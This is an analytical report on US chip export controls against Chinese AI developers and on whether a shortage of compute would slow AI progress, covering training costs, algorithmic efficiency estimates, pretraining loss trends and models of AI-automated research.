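The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The company reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train the model, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many people read that figure as the cost of building a model close to the US frontier.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula for training compute gives 3.3e24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4e24. At the H800's 16-bit peak, the reported hours could have supplied 9.9e24 FLOP, so DeepSeek needed only about a third of that peak, or a sixth of the 8-bit peak.

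But $5.6 million covers only chip time for the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at the H100's price. If final training took the same share of research computing as it did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent roughly $25–60 million on research computing in total.

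V3 was still cheap for what it could do. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Sonnet's training compute at 8 to 11 times V3's. An updated V3 from March 2025 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index, against 130 for the original Sonnet.

Opponents of the controls cite V3 as proof that Chinese engineers can work around them, and say that engineers may even have learned to use chips better because they were scarce. Supporters reply that V3 was the product of a loophole, since the H800 matched the H100's arithmetic and its slower links kept it outside the rules until October 2023. They also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

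Supporters of the controls have the stronger argument about V3 itself, since DeepSeek trained it on chips that the rules allowed at the time. But V3 showed that a good model needs less compute than many people had assumed, which makes any limit on chips less effective.

### What later Chinese models show

Chinese developers continued to train with much less compute in 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and index scores.

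| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0e24 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (China) | July 2025 | 4.8e24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5e25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2e24 | 145 |

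The estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. Even so, xAI seems to have used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for a model that scored two points lower.

The largest Chinese training runs that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 were ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5e25 FLOP, and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at about 3.6e25 FLOP. Grok 4 used 14 to 20 times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap amounts to 20 to 22 months. Chinese models were only about seven months behind in capability, so something other than compute must have made up much of the difference.

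One possible explanation for Chinese labs' progress is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say this is not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Anthropic blames distillation for the narrowing gap (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks models, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges this view. It is also easier to repeat an advance than to make it first, with or without access to the original developer's model.

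If distillation matters a lot, the capability gap could look small even if the controls are working. Chinese developers would save compute by learning from US models, but they would have trouble overtaking those models this way.

Export controls had not stopped Chinese models from getting bigger by mid-2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Kimi K3 until early 2027, and noted that its release could strengthen the case for either looser or tighter controls.

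### What Chinese developers say about chips

Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has been the most open about the shortage. In August 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs its cloud business, wrote in a company magazine that a severe lack of computing power had slowed model training and products, as 郑 reported. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that limits on both rented chips and its own might delay the next version of its Hunyuan model. Lau thinks the US embargo will slow AI but that Chinese suppliers will catch up, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

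These executives had an incentive to blame a shortage. Tang was answering critics who called Tencent slow, and he also said it had rebuilt Hunyuan several times. But Tencent was clearly willing to pay for more chips. Its capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 166 billion yuan, or more than $20 billion, up 179% from a year earlier.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects the shortage to last about two more years, according to the 21st Century Business Herald. The newspaper also reports that some Chinese data centres are underused. But China lacks large clusters with enough fast memory to train big models or run complex agents.

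Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028 and plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The model's quality will be a useful test of the case for controls, which assumes that Chinese chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's. DeepSeek has already used Huawei chips for some of its training.

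Z.ai and DeepSeek have delayed flagship models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to the November rule on overseas data centres and to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to block distillation. The rule can't be the whole cause, because it was less than two weeks old and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence.

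The rule may have a larger effect in 2027. An industry source quoted by the 21st Century Business Herald estimates that ByteDance rents 60–70% of its computing power, though some of that may be in China.

### The dispute over whether the controls work

#### Why compute might matter more than the model gap

Anthropic and many politicians who favour a hard line on China want tighter controls. They argue that compute determines how many experiments a developer can run and how many users it can serve, so the country with more compute is stronger even if both have equally good models. With six times the compute, US companies could run six times as many copies of the same model.

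The argument becomes stronger if AI soon does most of the work of building better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes this as the centre of the debate. Anthropic thinks the US has a limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can improve itself without human help. It also argues that the US can slow its development for safety only if China slows too.

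Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known opponent of the controls, treats self-improving AI as one more step in ordinary progress. If he is right, a lead of a few months is worth little because the rival country soon gets the same abilities, but if Anthropic is right, such a lead could decide who stays ahead. Evidence about today's gap can't settle their disagreement, which is about what happens later.

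#### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang argues that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on US chips. Alibaba's plans fit this argument, since a company that can't get Nvidia chips becomes a customer for Chinese ones. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips.

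Supporters of the controls reply that China wants its own chips whatever the US does. China has discouraged H20 purchases, which supports their view. Chinese chipmakers also already have plenty of customers. Their constraint is a shortage of HBM and lithography machines, which the US and its allies also restrict.

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two scenarios, counting chips the Chinese companies rent abroad. In one, the US lets them rent chips through US cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales.

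| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

For any given growth in Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement leaves the US with a larger lead. But if Huang is right that strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking grow fast and a looser policy keeps it slow, the US lead in 2030 would be 5× under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the US a larger lead in 2027, which matters most to those who think the next few years are decisive.

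#### Revenue, influence and leaks

The controls also cost US companies sales in China. The loss is smaller than it looks while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to other customers. US influence over Chinese engineers is harder to replace, since those who write their software for Huawei's chips may not come back to Nvidia's.

Opponents add that Chinese companies can get around the controls, and by the end of 2025 those companies were getting more than half of their compute from smuggled or rented chips. Supporters see this as a reason to strengthen the controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to AsiaOne. Kate Koren, the former Commerce Department official, said the revelations about Megaspeed had cast doubt on the argument Huang had done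 much to promote, that the US should sell chips to China.

Smuggling and unregulated rental weaken the export controls but don't make them useless. EconoTimes reports that prices for restricted chips have risen inside China, which suggests that smugglers don't bring in enough to meet demand. Rhodium Group thinks the US has to stop both smuggling and unregulated rental under either policy, since China has little reason to accept US terms while it can get the chips anyway. It expects the US government to settle on a muddled mix of the two policies.

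### Whether a lead in chips becomes a lead in use

The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but some US companies use Chinese models. Z.ai and Moonshot have supplied open-weight models to US clients, according to Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst cited by EconoTimes. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

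Open weights let a Chinese developer reach foreign users without having the chips to serve them, because the user's company or a US cloud provider supplies the hardware. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and on B200s, which China can't normally buy. Export controls therefore do little to limit how widely Americans use an open-weight Chinese model once it exists.

Price is the main attraction of open-weight models. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said their use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive", according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. The savings are much smaller compared with cheap US models. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost from 53%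 less to 41% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which is about as capable, depending on the test.

CAISI has also warned that security flaws and censorship in DeepSeek's models may pose risks to app developers, consumers and US national security. More chips would help US developers train open-weight alternatives, but most of the leading companies prefer to sell access to closed models.

Wide use of Chinese models doesn't necessarily bring their developers much revenue, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers may pay the developer nothing. Moonshot and Z.ai still need compute to train their next models, and Sun expects specialised AI companies like them to suffer most from the new restrictions. If their models fall further behind, US companies that haven't built products around them can switch to others fairly easily.

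## Would a shortage of compute slow AI progress?

A shortage of compute would probably slow AI progress, but nobody knows to what extent better methods could make up for missing chips. Until recently, researchers thought that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Newer work suggests that much of this gain appears only in large training runs. Developers use most of their research compute for experiments, so a shortage would also hold back the search for better methods. The main dispute is whether AI systems that do research could get around this limit.

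### How much compute better methods save

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed for a given result. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If an old method needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2.5e23, the gain is 4×.

For some years, the standard estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Epoch AI compared 231 language models and attributed any improvement that larger training runs could not explain to better methods. The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000×.

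In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce that total by removing newer techniques one at a time from a small modern model. Most gave a gain of less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the techniques together gave only 7.9× because their benefits overlap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that innovations they didn't test add less than another 10×, which puts the combined gain below 100×.

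They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM is an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, and the transformer replaced it after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes larger models. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens.

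All the innovations together give a gain of about 3,400× when extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023. The switch to transformers contributes 352× and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data contributes 3.7×, which together account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

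If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was really growth in compute, which made old ideas more valuable. Progress in methods would then slow when compute growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

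Suppose compute and the quality of the algorithms both start at 10, so capability is 100. Doubling only the quality of the algorithms changes nothing. Doubling compute as well raises capability to 400, and the usual method of measuring progress would attribute half of that fourfold gain to algorithms. But the paper also suggests another reading of the evidence, in which researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute to come, they might look for different methods.

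The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on how progress is defined. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain and better models gave 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they came to about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. They also think new architectures helped mainly by making very large runs possible, a benefit that small-scale tests can't detect.

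At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the gain at 16× to 60× a year. It tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given level of ability. Developers can match an existing model with less compute partly by copying its methods or training on its outputs, so the estimate is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve without more compute.

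### Where research compute goes

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $480 million of $5 billion. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that $480 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

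The $5 billion total is also uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the second figure was only one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and the final runs would account for about 7% of it. Either way, most of the money went to experiments and unreleased models.

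In 2024 OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final training runs by cutting the rest of its research and development spending by about 11%. This would have slowed its later progress, because developers find better methods through the experiments that the rest of that spending funds.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length, and extra compute for post-training became much more valuable.

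Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, specialised training data and time while competitors were releasing better coding models. OpenAI chose a smaller model instead. Its total spending on research and development compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 is weak evidence that a developer can do without compute.

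The saving was also partly a one-time gain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, each further increase would take as much compute as increasing pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without publishing how much compute it used.

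### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, as it had for the prediction of GPT-4's loss described in its 2023 report. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

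Small changes in loss can apparently accompany large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Pachocki. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a 40% chance and the later model gave it 47%.

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The lines meet in February 2026, and they calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since then. With steady growth in compute, the fall should have slowed down, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

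Part of the contrast comes from how little pretraining had improved before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI was improving its models mainly through post-training during that time. After that, anything close to normal progress in pretraining would have looked like an acceleration.

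The forum user gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that this is enough to explain the change. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving together. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it still had room to do so. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have been enough for one or more larger runs. On this account, the fall came from human research and chips OpenAI already had, and it would slow once OpenAI had caught up.

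Better data could also have contributed, as it did in Patel and Han's experiments. The test consists of code, so training on more code would lower the loss without improving the model as much at other tasks. AI systems could also have helped. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments with AI agents, but it expected bottlenecks to keep the overall pace of progress from rising as much.

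The measurements may be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden earlier progress, but it doesn't explain a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show directly how much of the fall comes from larger runs.

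### Why loss and ability can diverge

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a similar loss curve for the company. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

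Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of ability began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared, well before the loss began to fall faster. Two broad indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use a series of output tokens, which a test of single-token prediction would miss.

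A shortage that prevented larger pretraining runs would not stop all progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They were discussing an agreed limit on pretraining loss, which would leave developers free to use their chips for post-training, whereas a general chip shortage would restrict post-training too.

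### Could AI researchers replace scarce compute?

AI research needs compute for experiments and labour to design and interpret them. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, labour would become plentiful while compute stayed scarce. Economists describe the result with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The most important parameter is ρ, which sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The table holds compute at 1 and gives both inputs equal weight (α = 0.5).

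| Research labour | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With ρ at −1, the inputs are complements, so researchers soon run out of experiments to work on, and even unlimited labour only doubles output. With ρ at 0.5, the inputs are substitutes, and a hundred times as much labour gives 30 times the output, because researchers can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

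Any negative ρ puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be high. With compute fixed at 1, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ). If ρ were −0.25 instead of −1, unlimited labour would raise output 16-fold. So compute could limit progress in the long run and still allow a large burst of it first.

#### The evidence on substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily the inputs replace each other. They report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1−ρ). The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

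Their first version counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. At that elasticity, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 35-fold in the formula above.

The second version of the estimate counts the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so much that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

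Both results rest on 27 yearly observations and some rough assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies, so they set it at a third of training compute everywhere, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments each company could run constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong. The first result has better data behind it, but it changed when they controlled for the size of training runs, which should not have happened if it described research correctly.

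How much a shortage of compute would slow AI progress depends largely on how well small experiments predict large runs. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss shows that small experiments can be very informative. But Gundlach and colleagues found gains that appeared only at larger scales, so a researcher limited to small runs might discard a method that would work well at full size. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could test many improvements in data by training models on different datasets. But those tests would also use compute.

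#### Runaway progress without more chips

The answer matters most for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and labour are complements, this could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as methods improved, which they think implausible. If the two are substitutes, it could happen even if ideas became somewhat harder to find.

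In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that algorithmic gains that depend on growing compute make a software intelligence explosion less likely, but he expects the effect to be small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would take 1e26 FLOP, so the new methods seem to give a 3.3× efficiency gain, but the gain is 2.5× when they are tested at the 2025 scale.

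The correction is modest because companies compare methods that are at most a year apart, while Gundlach and colleagues looked back over a decade. Still, a drop from 3.3× to 2.5× removes about a quarter of the progress on the logarithmic scale that matters for growth rates, which could decide the outcome if conditions were close to the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to check.

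Human work can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. If the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on half of them raises research capacity at most fourfold. Automating 90% of the tasks raises the limit to a hundredfold.

#### Signs of faster research at Anthropic

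METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI labour speeds up progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who read only the public version, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving at least twice as fast as before, and that AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause.

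Others doubt that AI agents caused Anthropic's progress to double in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, it came partly from using more compute in post-training and is little evidence of whether labour can replace compute.

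### How long a shortage might delay AI

Few forecasts isolate the effect of compute growth, but a simple calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and a common assumption is that the gain from better methods grows threefold a year.

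| Case | Compute growth per year | Gain from methods per year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 5× | 3× | 2.6 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 3× | 2.9 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| Spending stops growing and methods improve more slowly | 1.4× | 1.9× | 7.1 |
| Spending stops growing but AI doubles the pace of research | 1.4× | 9× | 2.7 |

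If spending stopped growing, the milestone would come about two years late if methods kept improving at their usual rate. The delay would be four and a half years if methods improved by only 1.9× a year, the rate Patel and Han measured at a fixed small scale. There would be almost no delay if AI doubled the pace of research, which would turn a yearly gain of 3× into 9×. This last case assumes that a shortage of compute would not slow the AI systems doing the research, which is disputed.

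METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long the tasks take people. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this length grew faster for a time because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale. If that catching up stopped, the faster growth would have brought later milestones forward by less than a year in total, and progress would again depend on growth in training compute.

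Cotra, by contrast, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Few new chip factories could open in that time, so on her extrapolation a shortage would matter only if it slowed the research developers run on their existing chips. OpenAI has a more gradual goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TSMC plans to have at least two of its new 3 nm factories in production by then.
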